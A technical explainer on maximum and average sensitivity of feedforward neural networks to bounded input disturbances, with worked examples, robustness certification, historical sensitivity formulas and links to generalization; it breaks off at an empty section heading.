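# Maximum and average sensitivity of neural networks to bounded input disturbances

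## What maximum and average sensitivity measure

The sensitivity of a neural network is how much its output changes when its input changes slightly. It matters because the inputs a network receives in use are rarely exact. For example, a thermometer may read half a degree high, or a camera may add noise to a dark scene. Average sensitivity is the typical size of the resulting change in the output. Maximum sensitivity is the largest change that any input error up to a stated size can cause. Designers have mostly used average sensitivity, both to train networks and to choose between them. Maximum sensitivity matters in safety work, where even one bad output may be unacceptable.

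### The network and its disturbed input

A feedforward network is a function F that turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, into another, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. It consists of layers of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function f to the sum:

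output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, and there are no feedback connections. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed. Two common activation functions are ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, and tanh, a smooth curve that levels off at −1 and 1.

Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, use an example small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, two neurons in the middle, one output and no biases:

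h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂), h₂ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + x₂), y = ReLU(h₁ − h₂)

The input (0.5, 0.5) gives h₁ = 0.75 and h₂ = 0.25, so y = 0.5. This undisturbed input is the nominal input, x. The disturbance, Δx, is the error added to it, and the disturbance bound, δ, is the largest size Δx may have. If each input may be off by up to 0.1, one allowed disturbance is (0.1, −0.1), which moves the input to (0.6, 0.4) and the output from 0.5 to 0.7.

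Some disturbances arise accidentally in hardware, and the book *Sensitivity Analysis for Neural Networks* attributes these to machine imprecision. Others are deliberate. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes an attack in which researchers misled a road sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on signs. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, reproduce a dashboard photograph in which turning a single pixel green changes the network's classification from red traffic light to green. Such an input, with a small disturbance chosen by search to make the network err, is called an adversarial example. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, observe that these disturbances take little computation to find but seldom occur by chance unless they are large. They also note that the mathematics applies whether or not anyone intended the disturbance.

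Whether a disturbance is small depends on the norm, the rule for measuring a vector's size. The infinity norm is the largest entry in absolute value, and the Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, a faint haze that shifts every pixel by 0.1 has infinity norm 0.1 and Euclidean norm 2.8. Flipping one pixel from black to white has size 1 in both norms, so it is ten times as large as the haze in the infinity norm and about a third as large in the Euclidean norm. A sensitivity figure is therefore incomplete without its norm. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the norm and the radius as part of the robustness specification, and adds that neither norm is a perfect model of human perception.

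### The two definitions

For a nominal input x and disturbances drawn from a stated probability distribution, the average sensitivity is the expected size of the output deviation:

average sensitivity = E ‖F(x + Δx) − F(x)‖

Many authors average over the inputs as well. In *Output sensitivity of MLPs derived from statistical expectation*, Zeng (2002) took the expectation over errors in both inputs and weights, across all values in a continuous interval. Zeng and Yeung (2003) did the same for input errors alone in *A Quantified Sensitivity Measure for Multilayer Perceptron to Input Perturbation*. Others report a root mean square or a variance, which is easier to handle algebraically. More recently, Levene and Harris (2026) used a related measure in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, which examines how a network's mean squared error changes when noise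 disturbs its inputs.

The maximum sensitivity needs no distribution. It depends only on the nominal input, the norm and the bound:

maximum sensitivity = sup ‖F(x + Δx) − F(x)‖ over all Δx with ‖Δx‖ ≤ δ

The supremum, sup, is the smallest number that none of the deviations exceeds. For a continuous network, some allowed disturbance produces a deviation equal to the supremum, so "sup" can be read as "maximum". Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017) named this quantity "maximum sensitivity" in *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*.

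A single neuron with no bias or activation function shows how much maximum and average sensitivity can differ. Let y = 3x₁ − 4x₂, and let each input be off by at most 0.1. The output deviation is 3Δx₁ − 4Δx₂ for any nominal input. Its magnitude is largest when both errors are 0.1 in size and have opposite signs, which gives 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.

Now suppose the errors are independent and uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. Each has variance 0.1²/3, or about 0.0033. Because the errors are independent, the output's variance is the sum of their variances, each multiplied by the square of its weight, which gives (9 + 16) × 0.0033, or about 0.083. The root mean square deviation is the square root of that, about 0.29, and the mean absolute deviation is about 0.24. Only one draw in 48 moves the output by more than 0.6.

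Independent errors often partly cancel, so the average uses the squares of the weights, while the maximum adds their absolute values. Under a Euclidean bound of 0.1, the maximum drops to 0.5 because the two inputs can no longer both be wrong by the full 0.1. The worst disturbance is then (0.06, −0.08).

### Averaging or maximising over inputs

Both definitions concern one nominal input. To describe a whole network, one has to combine the results for many inputs, and here too one may take an average or a maximum. The two choices are separate, though discussions of "worst-case robustness" often run them together. With D for the size of the output deviation, they give four quantities:

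| | Average over inputs | Maximum over inputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Average over disturbances** | E over x of (E over Δx of D): typical effect of noise on typical data | max over x of (E over Δx of D): typical effect of noise at the most fragile input |
| **Maximum over disturbances** | E over x of (max over Δx of D): worst disturbance, typical data | max over x of (max over Δx of D): worst disturbance at the worst input |

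Robust accuracy, the usual score for image classifiers, belongs in the lower left cell, with a right-or-wrong outcome in place of D. Brau and colleagues define it as the probability that a randomly drawn example is classified correctly and keeps its class under every disturbance within the bound. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, and for 60 of those 90 no allowed disturbance changes the class. Its robust accuracy is 60%. Robust accuracy considers the worst disturbance for each image but averages the results over images, so it gives no guarantee for the next image.

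*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) presents the two left-hand cells as training objectives. Both average the loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction) over the data, but one averages over disturbances and the other takes the supremum over them. For networks that output a number instead of a class, *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) also combines an average over inputs with a maximum over disturbances. It bounds the expected value, over inputs, of the largest squared deviation near each input.

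Probabilistic robustness, by contrast, averages over disturbances. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it at a single input as the probability that the prediction stays correct under a random disturbance. A classifier can score very high at an input even when an adversarial example exists for that input.

The lower right cell is the strictest measure. For the small ReLU network with δ = 0.1 in the infinity norm, maximum sensitivity depends on the nominal input. It is 0 at (−0.5, 0.5), where the final ReLU stays off, 0.125 at (0, 0), and 0.2 at (0.5, 0.5). Wang and colleagues give 0.2 as the maximum over all inputs with both coordinates between −1 and 1. They want this maximum because a designer who must show that a vehicle will not collide in the next three seconds does not know which inputs will come. Checking only the inputs in a data set gives an estimate, since no data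 set contains every possible input.

No classifier that uses more than one class can satisfy this strict version, because some inputs lie right beside the border between two classes, where a tiny disturbance changes the answer. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) therefore requires stability only where the network's confidence, defined as the lead of its top score over the next, exceeds a threshold.

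### Reachable sets, slopes and distances

Maximum sensitivity is closely related to several older quantities, including the output reachable set, which is the set of all outputs that the network can produce from a given set of inputs. If the inputs are all points within δ of x, the maximum sensitivity is the distance from F(x) to the farthest point of the reachable set. It does not describe the set's shape. At the nominal input (0, 0), the small network outputs 0, and its reachable set is the interval from 0 to 0.125. Someone who knew only the maximum sensitivity would have to allow for outputs from −0.125 to 0.125, although this network cannot output a negative number.

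The local Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two points in a region. Multiplying it by δ gives an upper bound on the maximum sensitivity, provided the region contains all the allowed inputs. Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*, recall the standard result that, for a smooth function on a convex region, this constant equals the largest norm in the region of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. ReLU networks have kinks, and need a generalised derivative at those points.

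For y = 3x₁ − 4x₂ and the infinity norm, the Lipschitz constant is 7, and 7 × 0.1 = 0.7 is the maximum sensitivity. For the ReLU network at (0, 0), the same calculation overestimates the maximum. Where all the network's neurons are active, its output is 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, so the local Lipschitz constant is 2 and the product is 0.2, but the true maximum is 0.125. The output would change at the full rate of 2 only if x₁ rose while x₂ fell, and from (0, 0) this formula applies only in directions where both inputs rise.

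The modulus of continuity is the largest output change between any two inputs at most δ apart, as a function of δ. It equals the maximum sensitivity at the most fragile input. For a fixed nominal input, maximum sensitivity is what mathematicians call the local modulus of continuity. Dölz, Multerer and Palma (2026), in *Beyond Lipschitz*, argue that the whole modulus curve is more informative than one slope. Their example is tanh on the interval from −100 to 100. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, so for δ = 10 the slope alone allows a change of 10, though the output can never change by more than 2. The square root on the interval from 0 to 1 has no finite Lipschitz constant because its graph is vertical at 0, yet a disturbance of 0.01 never changes the output by more than 0.1.

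For a classifier, the natural quantity is the distance from x to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call this distance the maximal safe radius. It is the size of the smallest disturbance that changes the class, whereas maximum sensitivity is the largest output change that a disturbance of a given size can cause. Suppose the sign of 3x₁ − 4x₂ decides between two classes. At (1, 0.5) the score is 1, and an infinity-norm disturbance of size δ can lower it by at most 7δ, so the boundary is 1/7, or about 0.14, away. With more classes, the same reasoning applies to the difference between the highest score and each of the others.

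### Soundness, certificates and bounds

For networks of practical size, finding the maximum exactly usually takes too much computation. Most methods instead produce an upper bound, which the maximum sensitivity cannot exceed, or a lower bound, which it is shown to reach.

Suppose that, for the same ReLU network at (0, 0), an output change above 0.14 would be dangerous. The disturbance (0.1, 0) changes the output by 0.1, so the maximum is at least 0.1, but an untested disturbance might change it more. Wang and colleagues also apply an approximation that takes little compute and gives an upper bound of 0.144. This bound covers every allowed disturbance, but it is slightly above 0.14, so it can't show whether the network is safe. The exact maximum is 0.125, which proves that it is. If someone had found an allowed disturbance that changed the output by 0.15, that one example would have proved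 the network unsafe.

A certificate is a computed proof that no disturbance within the bound moves the output beyond a stated limit. It must rest on an upper bound because it covers every allowed disturbance. Xiang and colleagues prove the corresponding fact for reachable sets, that a network is safe if a set containing all its reachable outputs includes no dangerous output. If the set does include a dangerous output, the network may still be safe, because it may never produce that output. As Brau and colleagues stress, a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, and a stable prediction can still be confidently wrong.

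A method is sound if it never labels a network safe when some allowed disturbance makes it unsafe. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. A method is complete if it labels every safe network safe. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, note that a program which searches for a harmful disturbance and returns "safe" if it finds none is complete, because a safe network has no harmful disturbance to find. The program is not sound, because the search may miss a harmful disturbance that exists.

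The main result of Szász and colleagues is that verification can be unsound in practice, because a certificate for a network's exact function does not automatically cover the deployed program. Proofs about networks normally assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round, so the order of operations can change the result. In double precision with downward rounding, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on such details of the computer that runs them, and every verifier they tested gave bounds that the running network violated.

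The average sensitivity over disturbances no larger than δ can never exceed the maximum, so it is a lower bound on the maximum, and often a weak one. For the two-input neuron, the average is 0.24 and the maximum is 0.7. Xiang and colleagues therefore reject average sensitivity for safety verification, which needs an upper bound, but grant that it works well for improving learning algorithms, selecting weights and constructing architectures. Gaussian noise has no size limit, so an average over it may include disturbances larger than δ and need not be even a lower bound.

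## How average sensitivity is calculated and what it predicts

The simplest way to measure average sensitivity is to draw inputs and disturbances at random, run the network with and without each disturbance, and average the output deviations. The engineers who first studied the subject wanted formulas instead, because they were designing hardware and needed to know how precise its parts had to be before they had a trained network to test. Later researchers also used these averages to predict how well a trained network will do on new data.

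### From weight errors to input errors

*Sensitivity Analysis for Neural Networks* traces the subject to the 1960s, when Widrow investigated the probability that errors in the weights make a network misclassify. Widrow's neurons had only two possible outputs, so an error either flipped the output or had no effect, and the average deviation was proportional to the probability of a flip. In 1990, Stevenson, Winter and Widrow studied how often weight errors flip the outputs of a network with several layers of such neurons.

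Hardware also motivated Choi and Choi's (1990) *Sensitivity analysis of weights in multi-layer perceptron realizing continuous mappings*. A multilayer perceptron is a feedforward network in which each neuron receives every output of the previous layer. When its activation functions are smooth, limited precision in the weights shifts the output gradually instead of flipping it. Many different sets of weights can produce nearly the same outputs, and Choi and Choi (1992) asked which set an engineer should prefer in *Sensitivity analysis of multilayer perceptron with differentiable activation functions*.

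A chain of two linear neurons, y = w₂w₁x, shows why it matters whether the errors are in the weights or the inputs. The chain computes y = x both with w₁ = w₂ = 1 and with w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. Suppose each weight has a small independent error with standard deviation σ. The output's standard deviation is then about σ|x|√(w₁² + w₂²), which is 1.4σ|x| for the first set of weights and 10σ|x| for the second. Input errors affect both versions equally, because sensitivity to the input depends only on the function the network computes.

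Choi and Choi derived sensitivity formulas for errors added to the weights, errors proportional to the weights, and input errors. They began with one specific input and extended the measure to any inputs. Their simulations agreed well with the formulas when the weight errors were small.

Piché (1992), in *Robustness of feedforward neural networks*, treated the inputs, the weights and the errors in both as random, so that the results would not depend on a particular choice of weights. Piché derived simple expressions for the variance of the output error, which an engineer can use before training. Piché later studied how precise each weight update must be during training. This matters in practice because an update smaller than the hardware's rounding step may leave the weight unchanged.

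This general result assumes random weights, but a trained network's weights are not random. Yeung, Sun and Zeng (2001), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Multilayer Perceptron*, objected that Piché's model does not closely match a real multilayer perceptron and severely limits the errors. They derived an expression that removes those limits and covers all sigmoidal (S-shaped) activation functions. Yang, Ho and Siu, in *Computing and Analyzing the Sensitivity of MLP Due to the Errors*, used the central limit theorem, by which a sum of many independent terms is roughly normally distributed. They assumed that all inputs and weights are independent and identically distributed, which simplifies the algebra but again describes a random network better than a trained one.

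### Building up the expected deviation

Zeng and Yeung calculated the expected value of the output deviation instead of its variance, for a network whose weights are already fixed. Their inputs fill a hyper-rectangle, so each input can take any value in its own interval. According to *Sensitivity Analysis for Neural Networks*, an expectation reflects the output deviation more directly than a variance does, and this approach does not require the disturbance to be very small, unlike calculations that rely on derivatives.

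Zeng and He (2013), in *Computation of sensitivity of single hidden-layer perceptron to weight perturbation*, write out a later version of the calculation in full. Their formulas are for weight errors, but the same steps work for input errors. For one neuron in the first layer, with weights w, bias b, activation function f and a fixed input error Δx, the sensitivity is

s = E | f(w·(x + Δx) + b) − f(w·x + b) |

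Here w·x is the weighted sum of the inputs. The expectation is over the nominal inputs x, and everything else is constant. The absolute value prevents upward and downward deviations from cancelling.

A sigmoidal function always rises, so the output moves up if w·Δx is positive and down if it is negative. With Δx fixed, that direction is the same for every x, and one can therefore take the absolute value after averaging:

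s = | E f(w·x + w·Δx + b) − E f(w·x + b) |

Each of the two expectations is an integral over all the inputs, which is hard to compute directly. To simplify it, Zeng and He first replace f with a polynomial using the Remez algorithm, a method for finding the polynomial with the smallest maximum error on an interval. They then assume that the inputs are independent, each with a known distribution. Multiplying out the polynomial gives products of powers of individual inputs. Because the inputs are independent, the expectation of each product is the product of the expectations of its factors, so one integral over n variables becomes many integrals over one variable each.

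Suppose a neuron has a single input, uniform between −1 and 1, a weight of 1, no bias and a tanh activation. An input error of 0.1 always moves the weighted sum by 0.1, but it moves the output by only 0.076 on average, because tanh flattens as its input moves away from zero. Replacing tanh with the crude polynomial z − z³/3 gives 0.066, and a more accurate polynomial gives a value closer to 0.076.

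A layer's sensitivity is the list of its neurons' sensitivities. The next layer takes the first layer's outputs as its inputs, so the same calculation can be repeated, except that these inputs are no longer independent. They tend to vary together because the hidden neurons compute them from the same original inputs. Earlier versions of the calculation assumed independence anyway. Zeng and He avoid this assumption by writing each hidden output as a polynomial in the original inputs, which are independent, and multiplying out again.

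Zeng and He make a second approximation by replacing each hidden neuron's actual deviation, which varies with the input and may be negative, with a constant equal to its expected absolute value. The small network y = ReLU(h₁ − h₂) shows how large the resulting error can be, although ReLU is not sigmoidal. At the nominal input (0.5, 0.5), the disturbance (0.1, −0.1) raises h₁ by 0.05 and lowers h₂ by 0.15, so y rises by 0.2. Using only the magnitudes 0.05 and 0.15, and treating both as increases, would give a change of 0.1.

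Finally, the sensitivity of the whole network is defined as the sensitivity of its output layer, with one expected deviation for each output.

A weight error's effect on the weighted sum depends on x, so a neuron's output may go up for some inputs and down for others. Averaging before taking the absolute value lets these deviations cancel, so the result is no longer exact, even for the first layer.

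Zeng and He compared their formulas with simulations, using 10,000 random weight errors on networks that they had trained on small public data sets. For networks trained on the Iris and Wine data, they obtained these values:

| Hidden neurons | Iris, simulated | Iris, calculated | Wine, simulated | Wine, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.174 | 0.403 | 0.281 | 0.629 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.516 | 0.059 |
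| 7 | 0.059 | 0.117 | 0.183 | 0.225 |

Most of the calculated values are too high, by a factor of 1.2 to 3.6. Zeng and He conclude that the calculation is useful as a relative scale because calculated and simulated values follow the same trend. The trends match for the Iris networks, which the formula ranks in the right order, but not for the Wine networks. The Wine network with five hidden neurons is the most sensitive of the three in simulation but the least sensitive according to the formula.

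*Computation of CNN's Sensitivity to Input Perturbation* (Xiang, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to convolutional networks, in which each neuron receives a small patch of the image and many neurons share the same weights. Sensitivity is again calculated for single neurons, then for layers, then for the whole network. In tests on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the calculated sensitivity agreed with the actual output variation under Gaussian, uniform, salt-and-pepper and Rayleigh noise.

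### Choosing weights, precision and network size

Formulas like these let an engineer see how a design decision affects sensitivity before building anything. Zeng found that sensitivity to combined input and weight errors grows with the errors, up to a limit that depends on the number of layers and the number of neurons per layer. Sensitivity peaks at a certain layer width, and it falls as layers are added, leveling off once there are many. These results are averages over a range of possible weights, so an individual trained network may behave differently.

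Average sensitivity was originally applied to weight precision. Suppose a linear neuron has 100 inputs, each uniform between −1 and 1, and the hardware stores its weights, also between −1 and 1, in 8 bits. Neighbouring storable values are 2/256, or about 0.008, apart. If the rounding errors are independent and uniform, the root mean square output deviation is about 0.013. With 4 bits it is about 0.21, because each bit removed doubles the deviation. An engineer who knows how much deviation the application can tolerate can work out how many bits the weights need. In *Application of sensitivity analysis to hardware implementation of multilayer perceptron*, Sun, Duan and He use sensitivity analysis to choose both the network's structure and its number of bits before training.

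Sensitivity can also be used to reduce the size of a network. *Hidden neuron pruning for multilayer perceptrons using a sensitivity measure* (Yeung and Zeng, 2002) starts with a network that is larger than necessary and uses a sensitivity measure to decide which hidden neurons to remove. The aim is to reduce computation and improve performance on new data.

Designers of radial basis function networks face a similar decision. Each hidden neuron stores a reference point, called its centre, and responds most strongly to inputs near that point. The designer must choose how many centres to use and where to put them. In 2005, Shi, Yeung and Gao proposed a method based on sensitivity analysis. The version in *Sensitivity Analysis for Neural Networks* measures how sensitive the classifier is to the centres and uses the result to select "critical vectors" to serve as centres.

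### The localized generalization error model

A network that fits its training examples perfectly may still generalize badly, meaning that it does badly on new inputs. The localized generalization error model, which Yeung, Ng and others published in 2007, uses average sensitivity to bound the error on new inputs that are close to the training examples. An input is close if some training example differs from it by at most a number Q in every coordinate. The model excludes more distant inputs on the grounds that a network has learned nothing about them from its examples.

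Let x be an input near a training example x₀, and let t be the correct output. The error at x is the sum of three parts:

F(x) − t(x) = [F(x) − F(x₀)] + [F(x₀) − t(x₀)] + [t(x₀) − t(x)]

The first part is the output deviation from x₀ to x, the second is the error on the training example, and the third is the change in the correct answer. The root mean square of a sum is never larger than the sum of the parts' root mean squares. Squaring both sides, and adding a term ε because the training set is only a finite sample, gives the bound:

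R(Q) ≤ (√R_emp + √E[(Δy)²] + A)² + ε

R(Q) is the mean squared error over inputs within Q of the training examples, and R_emp is the mean squared error on the examples. E[(Δy)²] is the average sensitivity, here the mean squared output deviation when x is uniformly distributed around each example. A is the difference between the largest and smallest target values. The bound holds with a probability that the user chooses, and ε shrinks as the number of examples grows.

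If the root mean square training error is 0.1 and the root mean square deviation is 0.2, then without A and ε the bound is (0.1 + 0.2)², or 0.09. That is nine times the mean squared training error of 0.01, so a network with low training error can still have a poor bound if it is too sensitive.

The term A often makes the bound loose. In a classifier with targets 0 and 1, A is 1, so the bound exceeds 1 for every network. But A and ε are the same for all networks trained on the same data, so they do not affect comparisons between them. Those comparisons depend on training error and average sensitivity. As a network grows, its training error often falls while its average sensitivity rises, because a large network may fit the examples well but vary sharply between them.

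To select an architecture, the designer sets an acceptable error and calculates the largest Q at which each candidate network's bound stays below that error. The best candidate is the one with the largest Q, because that Q covers the widest neighbourhood around the training examples.

### Jacobian norms and generalization

*A Quantitative Study of Fault Tolerance, Noise Immunity, and Generalization Ability* (2000) related the three properties in its title by analyzing weight and input errors in multilayer perceptrons. Large experiments came much later, when Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained thousands of fully connected networks on four image datasets for *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*. Some networks had up to 65 layers, and others had up to 65,536 neurons in a layer.

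They measured sensitivity with the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a small Gaussian disturbance Δx whose entries are independent with variance σ², the output deviation is approximately JΔx, and

E ‖JΔx‖² = σ² ‖J‖²_F

The Frobenius norm therefore measures average sensitivity. For the neuron y = 3x₁ − 4x₂, the norm is 5. An input error uniform between −0.1 and 0.1 has a standard deviation of about 0.058. Multiplying this by 5 gives 0.29, the same root mean square deviation found earlier by adding variances.

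Novak and colleagues averaged this Jacobian norm over test images, which does not require labels. Their main comparison included only networks that had classified all, or at least 99.9%, of their training images correctly, so differences in performance on new images could not come from a failure to learn the training set. On every data set, networks with a smaller average norm tended to have a smaller generalization gap, the difference between performance on training data and on new data.

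The researchers also compared pairs of networks that differed in only one respect. Four changes each improved generalization and lowered the Jacobian norm: using correct labels instead of random ones, augmenting the data (adding shifted copies of the training images), using ReLU instead of a saturating activation function, and training on small batches instead of the full data set. The ReLU result surprised them because a ReLU output has no upper limit, so one might expect it to be more sensitive.

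Average sensitivity depends heavily on which inputs it is averaged over. Novak and colleagues measured the sensitivity of a network trained on MNIST along paths through the space of possible images. Sensitivity dropped sharply near the training images but stayed uniform along random paths far from any real digit. An average over random pixel values would therefore describe the network's behavior on inputs it is not used for. The hyper-rectangle calculation has this weakness if the assumed input distributions do not resemble the real data.

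The norm predicts less reliably whether a single image will be misclassified. Images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones. The cause is the softmax function, the last step of most classifiers, which turns the class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. When one probability is close to 1, small changes in the scores barely change the probabilities, so the norm can be small even when the network is confident in the wrong class.

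### The correlations of 0.97 and 0.65

Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, extended the question to convolutional networks and measured sensitivity before softmax. They added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to each input value, averaged the resulting changes in the class scores, and defined sensitivity S as the variance of that average over images and noise.

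In the first comparison, they trained several convolutional architectures, each in many sizes, on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained each network until its training loss was close to zero, then tested it on the full test set. For each network size, they averaged the logarithms of S and of the test loss over ten training runs. The correlation between these two averages was 0.97.

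The second comparison covered four larger designs, VGG13, VGG16, ResNet18 and ResNet34, with test accuracies of up to 87%. It also set S against the Jacobian norm, with these correlations with test loss:

| Measure | Before softmax | After softmax |
|---|---|---|
| S, from random noise | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Jacobian norm | 0.41 | 0.12 |

S was also about 14 times faster to compute than the Jacobian norm. A straight line accounts for 94% of the variance when the correlation is 0.97, but only 42% when it is 0.65. The practical problem is choosing between good networks, so the 0.65 correlation is more relevant. It is high enough to use S as a rough screen, but the designer would still have to test the leading candidates on labelled data.

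Forouzesh and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the difference. The first comparison mixed several architectures, used very little training data and averaged out the randomness of individual runs. Even in that comparison, the fit was poorer at low sensitivity, where the better networks are. Forouzesh and colleagues explain the poorer fit using the argument that links sensitivity to loss.

That argument divides the expected squared error on new data into bias, variance and noise. Bias is the squared error of the average prediction over many training runs of the same architecture, each from different random starting weights, and variance is how much the predictions differ between runs. Noise is error in the labels. Forouzesh and colleagues treat the labels as correct and take the bias to be close to the training loss, which is near zero, so variance is the main source of error.

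The link from variance to sensitivity relies on a property of ReLU networks without biases: multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. The output for an input x is therefore the Jacobian at x times x, and the deviation caused by a small disturbance is the same Jacobian times Δx. If the weights are random and independent with mean zero, both products have a variance that depends on the weights in the same way. The ratio between them is the ratio of the mean squared input σ_x² to the noise variance σ_ε². With K classes, and an approximate conversion from squared error to the cross-entropy loss used in training, the test loss L is

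L ≈ √( ½ · (K − 1)/K · S · σ_x²/σ_ε² )

Quadrupling the sensitivity should thus double the test loss. Forouzesh and colleagues call the derivation crude, and it treats trained weights as if they were random draws. The derivation is mainly useful for predicting when the correlation will weaken. The bias is not negligible early in training, or when there are too few training examples for a low training loss to imply a low bias, and sensitivity is a poor indicator of it. In their experiments, training ResNets on more images brought the results closer to the formula. Wrong labels also weaken the correlation, since S does not depend on labels.

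The paper's sensitivity measure, S, averages the signed changes in all the scores, so noise that raises one class's score and lowers another's by the same amount leaves S unchanged, although it may change the predicted class. Noise that raises every score equally increases S but does not change the probabilities after softmax. S can stand in for ordinary average sensitivity only if the deviations of the different scores are roughly independent, as the derivation assumes.

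Novak and colleagues found the Jacobian less predictive when they measured it before softmax, but Forouzesh and colleagues found it more predictive there. The two groups used different networks and measures of success. The scale of the scores may also play a part. Doubling all of a network's scores leaves its predicted classes unchanged but quadruples S and roughly doubles the test loss. Some of the correlation between S and loss may therefore reflect the size of the scores rather than the quality of the predictions.

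A smaller experiment by Forouzesh and colleagues on MNIST supports this concern. S had a correlation of 0.96 with test loss but −0.76 with classification error, so the less sensitive networks tended to make more mistakes. After calibration, which rescales the scores so that the probabilities match how often the network is right, the correlation with classification error was 0.09. A designer who wanted the fewest wrong answers, regardless of their confidence, could have chosen badly by picking the network with the lowest S.

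### Choosing an architecture before training

Since S needs no labels, it can also be computed for a network that nobody has trained yet. For a fully connected ReLU network with D inputs, K outputs and M hidden layers of H neurons each, with all weights drawn from a standard normal distribution, Forouzesh and colleagues derive

S = (D/K) · (H/2)^M · σ_ε²

Sensitivity grows with both width and depth in these ReLU networks, whereas Zeng found that it falls with depth in networks of sigmoidal neurons. The two results are compatible because sigmoidal neurons saturate and ReLU neurons do not. If two networks have the same H^M, the deeper, narrower one has the lower sensitivity because its divisor 2^M is larger.

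In the experiments, a trained network with four layers of weights and 500 neurons per hidden layer had the same sensitivity and test loss as one with five layers and 165 neurons. Narrower five-layer networks did better than both. Forouzesh and colleagues present the match as exactly what the formula predicts, but this is true only if M includes the output layer. If M counts only hidden layers, as in their derivation, the formula predicts that the five-layer network should match at about 126 neurons. The formula predicts the direction correctly, though it describes networks with random weights and the experiments used trained networks.

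Convolutional layers had a clearer advantage. A convolutional network had markedly lower sensitivity and test loss than a fully connected one when each had about 450,000 parameters. Common techniques such as dropout (switching off random neurons during training) and batch normalization (rescaling the values inside the network) also lowered both.

S measured before training also correlated strongly with the test loss after training, but only when the starting weights came from a standard normal distribution and training did not use dropout, batch normalization or max-pooling. The popular He and Xavier methods for setting the starting weights give wide and narrow networks the same initial sensitivity, so S cannot be used to distinguish between them. Most practical networks use such methods, so S is of little use for selecting a network before training.

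Both groups tested only fully connected and convolutional networks, most of them trained on small images. Novak and colleagues warn against applying their result to tasks such as weather forecasting, where there is less reason to expect similar inputs to have similar outputs. Forouzesh and colleagues found the same relation in one task of another kind, predicting house prices in Boston. They add that a correlation does not show that lower sensitivity causes better generalization.

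### Average sensitivity and expected error

Average sensitivity has a firmer connection to error when the inputs themselves are noisy. Let e be the network's error at the nominal input, and D the signed output deviation that a random disturbance causes. The expected squared error under noise is then

E(e + D)² = E(e²) + 2E(eD) + E(D²)

The last term is the average sensitivity in its mean squared form. If the network is linear and the noise has mean zero and is independent of the input and the target, the middle term is zero, and the average sensitivity equals the increase in expected error caused by the noise. In a nonlinear network, noise can also shift the average output, so the middle term may not be zero, but it is small if the network's errors at the nominal inputs are small. The change in mean squared error that Levene and Harris study is the sum of the last two terms.

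The equation also explains why engineers add noise to the inputs during training. A network that minimises squared error on noisy inputs must keep both E(e²) and E(D²) low, so the noise acts as a penalty on average sensitivity. Some researchers instead add the squared Jacobian norm directly to the training objective, which has much the same effect when the noise is small.

Suppose the neuron y = 3x₁ − 4x₂ has a mean squared error of 0.04 on exact inputs. Independent uniform errors of up to 0.1 in each input add 0.083, for a total of 0.123. The largest possible deviation is 0.7, and its square, 0.49, would overstate the added error almost sixfold. If the harm from an error is proportional to its square and the network runs many thousands of times, the mean of 0.123 determines the total harm. Finding the deviation that 99% of disturbances stay below requires a quantile instead. If even one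 deviation of 0.7 is unacceptable, the maximum is needed, because the average does not limit it.

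## Proofs that a small average does not limit the maximum

Three ReLU neurons are enough to make a network whose average sensitivity is almost zero and whose maximum sensitivity is 1. Suppose the network has one input, between 0 and 1, and computes

y = 20,000 × [ReLU(x − 0.29995) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.3) + ReLU(x − 0.30005)]

The output is 0 everywhere except on an interval of width 0.0001, where it rises to 1 at x = 0.3 and falls back to 0. The nominal input and the disturbance bound are both 0.5, so the disturbed input can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The nominal output is 0, so the deviation equals the output. Its maximum is 1, and its mean under uniform disturbances is the area of a triangle of height 1 and base 0.0001, which is 0.00005.

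Random testing with 5,000 samples will probably miss the spike. Each uniform sample misses it with probability 0.9999, so all 5,000 miss it with probability 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.61. A tester needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of hitting the spike, and a hit usually lands on one of its sides, well below the peak.

Halving the spike's width halves its mean and the chance that a random input lands on it, but its peak is still 1. As the width approaches zero, so does the mean, while the maximum doesn't change. Therefore, no formula that uses only the mean can give a useful upper bound on the maximum. Using the root mean square instead doesn't help, because it is only 0.0058 for this spike and also goes to zero as the width shrinks.

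### Spikes in networks with ordinary weights

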